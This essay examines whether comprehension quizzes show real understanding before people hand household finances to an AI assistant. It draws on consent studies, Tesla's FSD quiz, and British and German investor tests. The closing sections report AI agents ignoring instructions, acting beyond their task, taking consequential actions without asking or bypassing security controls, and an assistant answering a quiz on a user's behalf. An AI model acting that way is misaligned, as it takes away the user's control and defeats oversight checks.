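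Beskow and Weinfurt then interviewed about half the panel. More than three-quarters of the interviewees wanted a defined minimum of understanding, and most of them wanted it low for biobanks. About two-thirds of those who wanted a minimum thought that falling below it should have a consequence. About half of all the interviewees would still enrol people who failed. Beskow and Weinfurt call these proportions preliminary. Most of the experts found the questions hard, and one said it was troubling to care so much about the consent form yet be unwilling to exclude anyone who didn't understand it.

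Interviewees who would enrol people anyway often pointed out that biobanks carry little risk and have other protections, such as ethics review and oversight committees. Others appealed to autonomy. One ethicist argued that if someone has heard the explanation and says they know enough, it isn't the researcher's place to insist on testing them. Another thought that respecting autonomy means informing people and then letting them decide in their own way, even if they think about lunch during the explanation. Interviewees also said that a strict mark could hold up valuable research, and that the cost of extra explanation might halve the number of people a study could enrol. One thought it lacked compassion to invite people to join and then tell them that they just don't get it.

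Some interviewees, however, thought that a person who misses the essentials hasn't consented. "If we're going to get consent, it ought to mean something," one said. Another worried that people who misunderstood a biobank would spread the misunderstanding in their communities. Some supported exclusion because they expected it to be rare. They believed that any competent adult can grasp the essentials if someone explains them patiently.

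The survey gives some evidence against that last belief, since a third of people failed even after a review. But the review consisted of rereading the same part of the form. One interviewee stressed that a second explanation should use new words. An assistant can do this easily, so fewer people might fail a household check with good explanations than failed in the survey.

Some of the reasons for leniency don't apply to households. A householder who keeps paying the bills by hand doesn't deprive anyone else of a medical advance, and no ethics committee has reviewed the handover to the assistant. The argument from autonomy does apply, and it bears on whether refusing is paternalistic. The argument from low risk also applies, at least to paying the existing electricity bill.

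The interviewees also disagreed about which facts donors had to understand. One would not enrol anybody who expected absolute privacy, while another thought that biobanks protect privacy well enough for this misunderstanding not to matter much. One was satisfied if donors knew they could withdraw, even if they didn't realise that some samples would remain. The household's fifth question similarly covers both how to stop the assistant and which of its actions will still stand afterwards. A designer could give a point for each part, or require both and fail a householder who knows how to switch the assistant off but thinks that doing so cancels the phone contract.

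They disagreed even about the blood draw. One would explain again that the blood is for research and not for the donor's own health, but didn't think it mattered much if the donor still didn't understand. Another said that someone who doesn't realise you will use a needle probably shouldn't have their blood drawn. These answers may be compatible, because Millum and Bromwich's account requires donors to understand that a needle will be used, but not what the blood is for.

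### Answers for a riskier trial

Beskow and Weinfurt also asked the interviewees about a late-stage trial of a new cancer drug, in which the risks include physical harm. All said understanding mattered more there, but nearly all gave the same answers as before on whether to set a minimum and whether to exclude people who missed it. Those who had favoured exclusion for the biobank expected more right answers for the trial, while those who had opposed it wanted researchers to try harder to explain the trial but would still let people join.

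Only a few substantially changed their minds. One now wanted a strong threshold because the drug's side effects could make patients very sick or even kill them. Another said that in a trial with medical risks, data on how many people fail would matter less, even if that led to a high threshold. A third wanted patients to be able to consent in person.

Most of these experts, then, saw higher stakes as a reason to teach people more, but that didn't settle what to do about those who still failed. For the household, their view would justify asking more questions about the savings than about the bills, but the assistant would still have to decide whether to refuse to handle the savings after a wrong answer.

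### How much people understand in other studies

Low scores also occur outside biobanks. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 103 studies of people who had been asked to join clinical trials, or whose children had been asked. The table gives its estimates and their uncertainty ranges.

| What people understood or could do | Share | 95% confidence interval |
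|---|---|---|
| They may withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| They are taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% |
| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3% |
| The study's purpose | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7% |
| Other treatment is available if they withdraw | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4% |
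| The trial compares treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5% |
| Success is uncertain (no therapeutic misconception) | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2% |
| Name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomization | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

The intervals are wide because the studies differed. In some, researchers questioned people within an hour of consent, and in others, years later. The questions also differed, and fewer people showed that they understood a study's purpose when they had to explain it in their own words. Tam and colleagues found no improvement over 30 years. They suggest possible reasons, including that trials have become more complicated and that researchers haven't put enough effort into explaining them.

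If a pass requires several of these things together, fewer people will pass than you would expect from the separate figures. Suppose a check covers withdrawal, taking part in research, voluntariness, risks and confidentiality, and the estimates hold for a single group of people. At most 66% could pass, because no more than that understand confidentiality. If knowing one item made a person no more likely to know another, only 19% would pass. The real share probably lies in between, since people who grasp one point tend to grasp others. The biobank survey shows this pattern, as Kasperbauer and colleagues report that 20% of people answered all 21 questions correctly. Only 2% would have done so if everyone had an independent 83% chance on each question.

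More recent studies have found slightly better comprehension. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (2017) tested more than 4,000 people who had joined START, a trial of HIV treatment. The question on randomization was answered correctly by 81.2%, well above Tam and colleagues' average. The median score was 13 out of 16, and the middle half scored between 10 and 15. A pass mark of 16 would therefore have failed at least three-quarters of them, while a mark of 10 would have passed about three-quarters. The shorter form made no difference to the scores.

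In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026), Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues asked 334 healthy people to imagine they were patients considering a study, and gave each a long, medium or short consent form. The medium form did best, according to BlackDoctor.pro's *Shorter Clinical Trial Consent Forms Improve Participant Comprehension*. Its readers still got only 79.3% of the questions right on a 28-question test, which they took without being able to look back at the form.

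These tests mostly cover facts about research, such as placebos, that have no counterpart in a household. The closest items are the risks and the right to withdraw, which about a quarter to a third of trial participants didn't understand. A provider that set the pass mark for the five-question check at 100% from launch should expect many people to fail.

### People who understand and still fail

Some of those fails would be false fails, where the person understands well enough to consent. *Improving Translation and Cultural Appropriateness of Spanish‐Language Consent Materials for Biobanks* contains a likely example. Several people gave the wrong answer to a question about personal benefits, then insisted that being told about a serious, treatable illness would benefit them, which was a sensible reading of the form even though it didn't match the answer key.

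People also misread questions or tap the wrong box. Suppose a householder understands the delegation but has a 90% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others. The chance of getting all five right is then 0.9^5, or about 59%. With a 95% chance on each question, it rises to about 77%, so about 230 of every 1,000 such householders would fail at the first attempt despite understanding the delegation.

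Longer tests make this worse. A competent person who has a 95% chance of getting each question right has only a 34% chance of full marks on 21 questions. To raise that to 90%, each question would have to be so clear that such people got it wrong only once in 200 times. This is a practical difficulty for the standard view of consent, which calls for a long check and full marks.

Lowering the pass mark from five right answers out of five to four raises the chance of passing from 59% to 92% for someone with a 90% chance of getting each question right. The increase is the 33% probability of making exactly one mistake, which is 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1. The next table gives the chance of passing at different marks. The bottom two rows represent people who know much less.

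| Chance of getting each question right | Pass mark 5 of 5 | Pass mark 4 of 5 | Pass mark 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 59% | 92% | 99% |
| 60% | 8% | 34% | 68% |
| 50% | 3% | 19% | 50% |

These figures hold only if mistakes are independent. Someone whose mistakes cluster, for example because they sometimes take the test when tired, will get full marks more often than the table shows for the same average accuracy.

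### What a lower mark lets through

The lower mark also produces more false passes, where someone passes without understanding what the test is meant to cover. Someone with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly passes 8% of the time when the mark is five and 34% when it is four. If the mark were three, which is what the householder in the running example scored, most such people would pass.

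The table also doesn't show a worse problem, which is that real householders may know four of the facts well and be wrong about the fifth. With a mark of four out of five, a householder who firmly believes that the assistant can't lock up the savings will pass if they answer everything else correctly. That mistake loses them one point, the same as misremembering the payment limit by a few pounds.

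One remedy is to require right answers on the most important questions and allow a mistake elsewhere. Suppose the householder must get the questions about payments and savings right, plus at least two of the other three. Someone with a 95% chance of getting each question right then passes 90% of the time, compared with 77% under the original rule, while a householder who is wrong about the savings still fails. This is closer to the panel's revised views than a lower overall score would be, because many panelists still wanted a minimum but with fewer facts in it.

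The right pass mark also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 householders understand the terms and have a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, while the other 300 don't understand and have a 60% chance. A pass mark of five would then fail 158 people who understand and pass 23 who don't. A mark of four would fail 16 who understand and pass 101 who don't. The lower mark spares 142 competent people a refusal but lets through 78 more who don't understand, so it is better unless wrongly passing someone does at least about 1.8 times as much harm as wrongly failing someone.

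For the electricity bill, a false pass probably does no more harm than a false fail. A false pass might lead to a late fee, while a false fail leaves someone with another month of paperwork. For the savings, a false pass could leave the household without money it needs for three years, while a false fail usually means a few lost minutes and some annoyance. The pass mark should therefore be stricter for the savings. A single mark would be too strict for the bills or too lax for the savings, so a designer would do better to test them separately.

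### Full marks with unlimited retakes

Retakes let more competent people pass under a strict mark. A competent householder with a 77% chance of full marks has a 95% chance of passing within two attempts, if the attempts are independent. Retakes also help guessers, so a pass becomes weaker evidence of comprehension.

The Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers agree to make their genetic data public, has used an entrance exam of this kind. Candidates had to answer every question correctly but could retake the exam as often as they liked. According to the project's logs for 2010–2011, about as many people gave up at the exam as went on to enroll.

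Formally, the exam never permanently refused anyone, but it kept many people out. Some may have understood the project well but tired of the questions, which would make them false fails in practice. Others may have learned from the exam what publishing a genome involves and decided against it, in which case the exam worked as intended. A provider that counted only the householders who eventually passed its check would miss both groups.

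## Passing without understanding

In the Netherlands, drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they first activate Tesla's supervised driving software (The Next Web, 2026). The software steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns on most roads, while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, examined it for more than a year and a half before approving it in April 2026.

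### Two questions before the car will steer

*Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, lists the steps for enabling Full Self-Driving (FSD). With the car parked, the driver taps "I Understand" on a pop-up window, watches a video and takes a quiz. Anyone who gives a wrong answer has to take the quiz again. Stumpf's *Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe* describes the two questions. One asks the driver to pick the image in which the software is active. The other, to which the right answer is yes, is "Are you responsible for safe vehicle operation while FSD (Supervised) is active?"

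The image question is about the display's steering-wheel icon, which is grey when the software is available and blue when it is driving. Someone who mixed up the two could let go of the wheel when nothing was steering the car. The other question resembles the one about who bears the loss if the household assistant makes a mistake.

But the quiz covers few of the manual's warnings. A driver could pass without knowing that the software may, in rare cases, not stop for a stop sign or traffic light, or that the car may not brake for obstacles if the driver presses the accelerator while the software is active.

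The quiz helps Tesla meet *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a rule from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) on approving systems that assist a driver who stays in control. According to Stumpf, it requires manufacturers to educate drivers about how such a system performs, to avoid "misinterpretation, overestimation, or difficulty". This duty doesn't include testing, so a good video could fulfil it even if the quiz afterwards were too easy to show who had learned anything.

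When RDW explained its approval, it attributed the system's safety to strict driver monitoring and didn't mention the quiz. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take over. A driver who keeps ignoring warnings loses the software for the rest of the trip, and after five of these "strikeouts" Tesla suspends it for a week. RDW has since approved stricter monitoring with earlier warnings, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*.

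Monitoring makes a false pass less dangerous, because the car can react when someone who answered "yes" starts looking at a phone. A household assistant has much less evidence of a misunderstanding, because a householder who misunderstood the three-year lock-in behaves like one who understood it, until the boiler breaks and they need the money.

### A quiz that corrects the product's name

Tesla called its product "Full Self-Driving" in Europe until October 2026. A buyer might reasonably have concluded from that name that the car is in charge, which is the wrong answer to the question about responsibility. Germany's transport ministry called the name "somewhat misleading", and Tesla offered to use "Tesla Assisted Driving" instead, according to TechRadar's *Germany could force Tesla to ditch its misleading ‘Full Self Driving’ name*. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) dates the change on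 Tesla's European websites to 8 October. On 3 November RDW announced that it had approved the new name for the car's display, the manual and all other information for drivers. Tesla is keeping the old name in the United States for now, according to Daily Sabah's *Tesla renames FSD to 'Assisted Driving' in Europe after criticism*.

American regulators had objected too. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly in its marketing (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla says the agency never proved that consumers were confused (electrive, *Autopilot debate*, 2026).

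Half of the quiz does seem to exist largely to correct what the name implies. Stumpf similarly writes that the questions help with a distinction Tesla has had trouble with. But a car that can drive itself to the shops invites overconfidence whatever its maker calls it. Electrek, a news site about electric cars, argues that even experts who understand the risks come to overtrust such systems. It cites research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety on adaptive cruise control, a much simpler technology, which found that drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month of use. A better name or a first-day quiz does little about a habit that forms over the following weeks.

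Tesla could find out how much of the confusion comes from the name by asking new owners about responsibility before they watch the video, and by comparing countries that use the old name with countries that use the new one. The results would also be relevant to its dispute with California. The current quiz can't show the name's effect, because drivers take it just after watching a video that gives them the answers.

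A household provider could make the same mistake. If it advertises "your savings on autopilot" and then asks whether savings can lose value, it is testing people for a confusion it helped cause. Rewriting the advertisement would cost less than refusing customers, and would also help those who guess their way through the quiz. When many people miss the same question, the provider should check its marketing before blaming them.

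### How far guessing gets someone

Tesla's question about responsibility has two possible answers. If the other question offers two images to choose from, a driver who guesses at random has a 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% chance of passing. The chance of passing at least once in five independent tries is then 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%.

Two questions with two options each allow only four combinations of answers, so if the quiz stays the same, a driver who never repeats a combination will pass by the fourth try. Few drivers would need to guess on the question about responsibility, because the company plainly wants them to answer "yes".

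The household's five questions seem much safer, provided the wrong options are plausible. With four options each, a random guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of full marks, compared with 1 in 32 if each question has two options. But if two of the four options are obviously silly, guessers can rule them out, and the chance goes back up to 1 in 32.

Immediate retakes weaken the test further, especially if the screen shows which answers were wrong. The householder can then keep the right answers and try a new option for each of the others, without reading the explanation. This guarantees full marks by the fourth attempt if each question has four options, and by the second if each has two.

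Researchers who test how well clinical trial volunteers understand a study face the same problem. An older review in Applied Clinical Trials looked at nine studies of how well people understood consent forms and similar documents. It points out that multiple-choice questions test whether people recognise the right answer, which is easier than recalling it. In one of the studies, people heard information about an HIV vaccine trial and answered 20 three-option questions. They got 70% right with the standard information and 83% with a simplified version. Someone who guessed every answer would average about a third. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know an answer, they knew about 55% of the answers with the standard version and 75% with the simplified one.

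That correction works for the average of a group, but it can't show which of one householder's five answers were guesses. Asking for answers in the householder's own words would help. For example, an assistant could ask "If your boiler broke in January, could you get at this money?" and judge the reply. But it would mark some replies wrongly, and a provider that gains from every pass would have little reason to mark strictly.

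Applied Clinical Trials also criticises most of the nine studies for relying on "face validity", which means only that a test looks as if it measures the right thing. Two of the studies addressed whether their questions measured comprehension and whether repeated testing gave similar scores, and the other seven addressed neither. The obvious way to test a household check would be to follow people who passed and see whether the assistant's actions later surprised them.

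### How many of those who pass understand

Passing even a fairly good test can be weak evidence of understanding, depending on how many people understood the terms beforehand and how many attempts they get. Suppose 60 of every 100 householders understand the terms, and 90% of them pass on the first attempt, along with 30% of the other 40. Then 66 people pass, 54 who understand the terms and 12 who don't, so 82% of those who pass understand them.

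Now suppose that people can retake the test, without learning anything in between, until everyone who understands and 80% of those who don't have passed. Those who pass now include 60 people who understand and 32 who don't, so the share who understand falls to 65%, compared with 60% before anyone took the test. A pass therefore gives the provider almost no evidence that a householder understands.

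A pass is weaker evidence of understanding after retakes. On the first attempt, people who understand are three times as likely to pass as people who don't (90% against 30%). After the retakes, they are only 1.25 times as likely (100% against 80%). Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio, and when it is 1, a pass is no evidence of understanding.

The table shows how quickly this happens if each attempt is independent and everyone who fails tries again, up to the limit.

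| Attempts allowed | Pass rate of those who understand | Pass rate of those who don't | Share of passers who understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 82% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 74% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 70% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 83% | 64% |

Most competent people who fail the first attempt by mistake pass on the second. Almost none of them are left to take later attempts, so nearly all the additional passes go to people who don't understand. This is an argument for allowing one retake and then requiring something different.

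Teaching people between attempts can let more of them pass without lowering the share who understand. After the first attempt, 34 of the 100 householders have failed, of whom six understood the terms and 28 didn't. If the assistant then explains the terms again in new words, and half of the 28 now understand, 20 of the 34 understand when they take a second test. At the same pass rates of 90% and 30%, about 18 of those 20 pass, as do about four of the 14 who still don't understand. In total, 88 people have passed and 82% of them understand, the same share as after the first attempt, when 66 had passed. Without the teaching, 80 people would pass within two attempts, and 74% of them would understand.

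Retesting people after an explanation works only if the second test uses new questions. If the assistant says that the savings may be out of reach for three years and then asks how long they may be out of reach, a householder can remember the number for ten seconds without realising that it rules out using them for a new boiler next winter. The Personal Genome Project's exam required full marks but allowed unlimited attempts, so passing a retake could have reflected either understanding or short-term memory, depending on whether the candidate had studied in between.

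### Limits on retakes in British finance

Financial regulators have had to deal with this because investment firms, like Tesla or the provider of a household assistant, make money when customers pass. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms to give members of the public an appropriateness test before selling them certain high-risk investments, including crypto and peer-to-peer loans. The firm asks questions to find out whether the customer has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. Someone who fails can't buy the investment, whereas for many other complex products the firm only has to warn them.

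The rules for these investments, which took effect in 2023, require a customer who has failed the test twice to wait at least 24 hours before retaking it. They also bar the firm from simply leading the customer to the right answers.

According to the figures in the table, the wait begins at the point where further attempts stop helping competent people. It makes repeated guessing tedious and gives people time to read, but it doesn't make a third guess less likely to succeed, since a person who learns nothing overnight still has a 30% chance in the morning. The limit on coaching matters more, because the number of attempts is irrelevant if a firm supplies the answers.

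The household's check, which allows immediate and unlimited retakes, would be laxer than this, even though some of the decisions are comparable. An assistant with standing authority over savings might buy investments that the householder would have had to pass a test to buy in person. If the assistant also answered the regulator's questions, the householder would never see them.

Both rules are harder to apply to an assistant than to a crypto exchange. An exchange can keep its explanations separate from its quiz, but explaining is a large part of an assistant's job. Someone who fails the check will naturally ask what they got wrong, and an honest reply reveals the answer. The assistant can still explain fully, as long as its next check asks about a different situation.

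### Approving without reading

Jalopnik's *European Tesla Owners Now Have Full Self-Driving* argues that passing a quiz once isn't enough and drivers should acknowledge their liability every time they activate the software. Repetition might help drivers remember that they are liable, but people who use AI agents already get repeated confirmation requests, and many have stopped looking at them closely.

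Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because an attentive user would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless. Measuring inattention would require mixing in requests that a careful person would refuse and counting how many were approved.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, another Anthropic study from 2026, found that new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Instead of approving each step, they may have watched the work and stepped in when something looked wrong. Programmers can do that because they see the changes as they appear, but someone who isn't watching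 when the assistant signs a phone contract can't step in.

A survey by Salerno and colleagues independently supports this, since many of the practitioners admitted to skimming requests or approving them by default.

Someone who reads a request for approval may still lack what they need to judge it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* argues that effective oversight takes more than placing a person nominally "in the loop". The person must be able to intervene, know enough about the situation, have the authority to act and have a procedure to follow. The paper adds that an agent may present a confident account of what it is doing, which encourages people to defer to it. Suppose the assistant writes, "I've found a better account for your savings. Shall I move them?" The user can read every word and approve the move without learning that the new account locks the money in, because the request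 doesn't mention it.

This evidence concerns quick approvals, and a five-question quiz takes more effort than a single tap. But if a provider repeated the same quiz every month, it would probably become routine too, with the householder remembering the answers but forgetting the reasons for them. Questions that change with the situation would take longer to become routine.

### When an assistant takes the test

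The calculations so far depend on the householder answering the questions, but an AI assistant could answer them instead. A householder who wants to skip the quiz could pass the questions to a different assistant, or an assistant that already fills in the householder's online forms might fill in the quiz too. Current systems would have little trouble answering five multiple-choice questions about terms they can read.

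A few such cases make a pass considerably weaker evidence of understanding. In the example of the 100 householders, if a fifth of the 40 who don't understand have an AI answer for them and it always passes, the first-attempt pass rate among those 40 rises from 30% to 44%. The share of passers who understand then falls from 82% to 75%. The true effect could be larger, because the people who most want to hand over a chore are probably also the most likely to hand over the quiz about it.

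An assistant that sets a comprehension check can refuse to answer it for the householder, but it can't stop them from asking a competitor's product. A provider that tried to prevent this with cameras or strict time limits would make the check far more intrusive than the paperwork it replaces. It would also penalise people for getting help that may have taught them something. A householder who asks another AI what a question about fixed terms means, and reads the reply, may end up better informed than one who guesses alone.

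A conversation is somewhat harder to outsource than a form. When the assistant first finds the three-year account, it could ask how the lock-in would affect the household's own plans, and follow up if the answer is vague. The householder could still paste in replies from elsewhere, but answering directly would often be easier.

### Whether a weak test at least makes people pause

A defender of weak tests might accept these criticisms but reply that even a bad quiz makes people stop for a minute before they hand over their savings. This is partly right, because a question can inform someone who has to guess at the answer. A householder who had never thought about fixed terms learns from "Can the savings end up locked away?" that this might happen. Tesla's question about responsibility may likewise inform a driver who had taken the old name literally.

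People also skip long explanations. Applied Clinical Trials describes a study in which parents spent about 14 minutes on a vaccine pamphlet of more than 18,000 words. Finishing it would have meant reading almost 1,300 words a minute, so they can't have read it all, yet they answered 56% of the questions correctly. People probably pay more attention to a short question they must answer before continuing than to a paragraph deep in a long pamphlet.

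However, the benefit here comes from the question and the pause, and neither requires a pass mark. The assistant could display one sentence about the lock-in and wait a day before the first transfer. Justifying the quiz would require evidence that people who take it avoid more mistakes than people who get a warning of the same length. A provider could test this by randomly giving new customers either the quiz or the warning, then asking them a month later what the assistant may do with their money.

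A weak quiz can also do harm that a plain warning doesn't, because once a householder has passed, both they and the provider may assume that the householder understands. In the example with repeated retakes, 32 of the 92 people who passed would not understand, and they might pay less attention to the assistant's later messages about their savings than if nobody had tested them.

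## What a real pass protects against

A householder who passes a good comprehension check knows, for example, that the assistant may put their savings in an account with a three-year lock-in. That knowledge alone doesn't protect the money. The check prevents a harm only if it improves the householder's understanding, the better understanding changes their decision or its terms, and the new decision turns out better than the old one would have.

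The check's effect shrinks at each step. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 householders don't know about the lock-in, and the check teaches 200 of them. Fifty of those 200 then tell the assistant to use only easy-access accounts. If five of the 50 would have needed the money within three years, the check has kept five households from running short of cash. The true figure could be much higher or zero, and a provider that looks only at test scores can't tell which.

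The 700 householders who already knew about the lock-in also pass, and their passes are genuine. But the check protected none of them, because they would have made the same decision without it.

### Whether understanding makes people less willing

Suggestive evidence on how understanding affects decisions comes from medical research. *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research* (Niyibizi, Speight and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 658 and 753 usable responses. Participants imagined that a relative had suffered bleeding around the brain and couldn't make decisions. They read a consent form for a trial comparing two intravenous fluids that doctors already use, and said how likely they were to enrol the relative.

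Two questions tested whether participants understood what the trial was comparing and how it would assign treatments (a computer would do so at random). In the first experiment, 94% of those who got both questions wrong would have enrolled their relative, compared with 65% of those who got both right. The second experiment had a similar gap, 97% against 74%.

These results don't show that teaching people about the trial would turn many of them against it, because the researchers didn't decide at random who would understand, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Someone who rushes through a survey may pick wrong answers and click "very likely" for the same reason. The researchers excluded people who failed either of two attention checks, which probably removed some rushed responses but not all. People who trust doctors may also read less carefully and agree more readily. And people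 with a university degree were more willing to enrol a relative in both experiments, so any connection between education and right answers would distort the comparison.

One accidental result shows how much the choice of participants matters. Each experiment included a group that read the same form, and 75% of that group would have enrolled their relative in the first experiment, compared with 88% in the second. The second set of participants had more degrees, and more of them had made medical decisions for someone else.

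The researchers did randomly assign the form's wording. In the first experiment, a clearer passage on who pays for injuries raised the share who understood this from 25% to 51%, but willingness hardly changed (73% and 75%). In the second, one of two revised forms raised the share who understood random assignment from 44% to 59%. Willingness was 88% with the original form and 85% with that revised form, a difference that could easily be chance.

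These results show that better explanations can teach people something, but they are too weak to show that what people learn leaves their decisions unchanged. If the whole 23-point gap in the second experiment were due to understanding, teaching an additional 15% of readers about random assignment would lower willingness by only three or four points, about the difference the researchers saw. They had designed the experiment to detect differences of ten points, so it could have missed a real effect of this size.

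Learning can also make people more willing to agree. The clearer passage on injuries mainly reduced the share of people who thought insurers might treat research injuries differently, from 32% to 12%, and barely changed the share who wrongly expected the sponsor to pay for everything. A homeowner who fears that the assistant could sell the house might delegate more after learning what it is allowed to do.

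All these choices were hypothetical, and they allowed only degrees of yes or no. Someone managing a household has more options, such as delegating the bills but keeping control of the savings, so a check could help even if nobody who took it refused to delegate.

### A required test for German investors

Germany now requires a test before people make a much riskier financial decision, buying a turbo certificate. The certificate is a bet, magnified by borrowing, on the price of an asset such as a share or a currency. If the price touches a set level, the certificate expires at once and the buyer loses almost all the money they put in, even if the price recovers an hour later.

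The *Opinion on the product intervention measures relating to turbos* (2025), from the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, describes a rule proposed by Germany's financial regulator, BaFin. Before buying, members of the public must correctly answer at least six standard multiple-choice questions about how turbos work. The seller shows them the right answer to any question they missed, and may let them retake the test as often as they like. A pass lasts at most six months. The rule has been in force since 16 June 2026, according to PayTechLaw's *Turbo Certificates on a Leash*.

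BaFin analysed about 113 million turbo transactions by roughly 543,000 German customers between 2019 and 2023, and found that 74.2% of the customers lost money. Across all customers, the average loss was €6,358 and the total loss was more than €3.4 billion. A test that kept a tenth of them away from turbos would have saved them about €345 million, assuming they would otherwise have lost the average amount and didn't put the money into something equally risky.

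It is unclear whether the test keeps anyone away. Sellers already had to assess whether turbos were appropriate for a customer, and on average 21% of customers got a negative result. These customers were allowed to continue, and at least two sellers told BaFin that about 90% of those with a negative result traded turbos anyway. But they had already decided to trade, and people don't necessarily learn what a turbo is from a negative assessment.

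The same data give a reason to doubt that knowledge prevents losses. About 70% of customers who made between one and ten transactions lost money, compared with 91% of those who made more than 1,000. Someone who has traded turbos a thousand times presumably knows that they can expire worthless. The figures show that many people keep trading at a loss long after they could have passed a quiz about turbos. They don't show that understanding is useless, because the costs of frequent trading add up, and the people who understand turbos best may have stopped early or never bought any.

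Apparently nobody has yet published a study of whether the German test changed what people buy. *Börsenumsätze strukturierter Wertpapiere* (2026), from BSW, the German trade association for structured securities, puts exchange turnover in knock-out products, which include turbos, at about €25.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. BSW's figure for the first quarter was about €24.4 billion. These figures can't settle the question yet, because the test applied only in the last two weeks of the second quarter and turnover also rises and falls with the markets.

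Along with the test, BaFin introduced a standard warning that seven in ten customers lose money, and banned sellers from offering volume discounts and other benefits. If later figures show that purchases fell, any of the three measures could be responsible. The Netherlands restricted turbos earlier without requiring a test, but it also capped the amount of borrowing, so comparing the two countries wouldn't isolate the test's effect either. The best evidence would come from a seller that, before the law required everyone to be tested, gave some new customers the test and others the same information without it.

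A check can change decisions without improving them. Somebody who declines a turbo can keep the money in the bank, where it is fairly safe. But a householder who declines the assistant goes back to paying bills by hand, and may pay some late or leave savings in an account that earns nothing.

### How long a pass stays valid

A clinical trial in Botswana shows what happens to people's understanding after they pass a comprehension check. The trial tested long-term use of a drug to prevent tuberculosis in adults with HIV. *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants* (Chaisson, Kass and colleagues, 2011) reports that volunteers had to get at least 16 of 20 true-or-false questions right before they could join. Those who failed discussed the trial again with a nurse and retook the quiz. Twenty-five people failed twice and couldn't join, while 1,995 enrolled.

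About two years after recruitment began, the investigators decided to repeat the quiz every six months. At enrolment, 80% of participants had passed on their first attempt and nearly all the rest on their second. At the next quiz only 63% passed, so more than a third of people who had once met the standard no longer did.

Part of this was probably forgetting, since the second quiz came about two years after the first for people who had joined early. Some people may also have passed originally without a firm understanding. Those who failed on their first try had a median score of 15, one short of the pass mark, so many needed only one more right answer. They were also more likely to fail the later quizzes than people who had passed the first time.

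Nobody had to leave the trial for failing a later quiz. Nurses went over the information again, and the pass rate rose to 72% at the third quiz and 76% at the fourth. The review may have helped, or participants may have improved by taking the same quiz repeatedly. Some participants also left the trial or died, which could have changed the mix of people taking the later quizzes.

Forgetting matters more for some of the household's five questions than for others. A householder who has forgotten how long a phone contract lasts knew it when they gave permission. But someone who has forgotten how to stop the assistant can't withdraw a permission that is still in effect. If a provider repeats only one question after six months, it should probably be the one about how to stop the assistant.

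With an assistant, the right answers can also change while the householder still remembers the old ones. As permissions build up in the way Nama describes, answers that were right in January can be wrong by June, within Germany's six months.

A software update can do the same to every customer overnight. If the new version can open accounts and the old one could only move money between existing ones, a pass from last week no longer covers what the assistant may do with savings. The provider could keep a record of the right answers. When an update or a new permission changes one of them, the pass lapses for that question, and the assistant asks it again before using the new power. Householders would not have to retake the quiz after the many updates that change none of the answers.

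A comprehension check wouldn't catch an update that leaves the assistant's terms unchanged but makes it worse at keeping to them. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Internal testing had found it better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. If a household assistant had switched to such a model, the householder's five answers would have stayed the same but become a less reliable guide to what the assistant would do.

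### When the assistant exceeds its authority

The first question in the household's check is which payments the assistant can make without asking. "Bills up to £200" may be the right answer, but it could mean either that the bank blocks larger payments or only that the assistant has been told not to make them. In the second case, a householder who answers correctly knows the assistant's limit but not whether the assistant will stay within it.

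Users of current agents often complain about this difference. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for posts about agents departing from users' expectations, and checked a sample of its labels by hand. They found 6,623 reports of failures. In 13.0% of these, the agent ignored an explicit instruction, in 7.5% it acted outside the task, and in 4.2% it did something consequential or hard to reverse without asking.

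These percentages are shares of complaints, mostly from people who write software, so they don't measure how often agents fail. The share of complaints about agents departing from instructions or plans also fell over the 18 months, from about 31% to 21%. Still, users in these cases may have fully understood the authority they gave the agent, and better-informed users would have had the same experience.

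The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of failures. The failures participants judged most serious tended to be those they thought hardest to notice, such as an agent bypassing a security control. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, and many were imagining it rather than recalling one. But if they are right, a householder can't count on spotting the worst mistakes in time to limit the damage.

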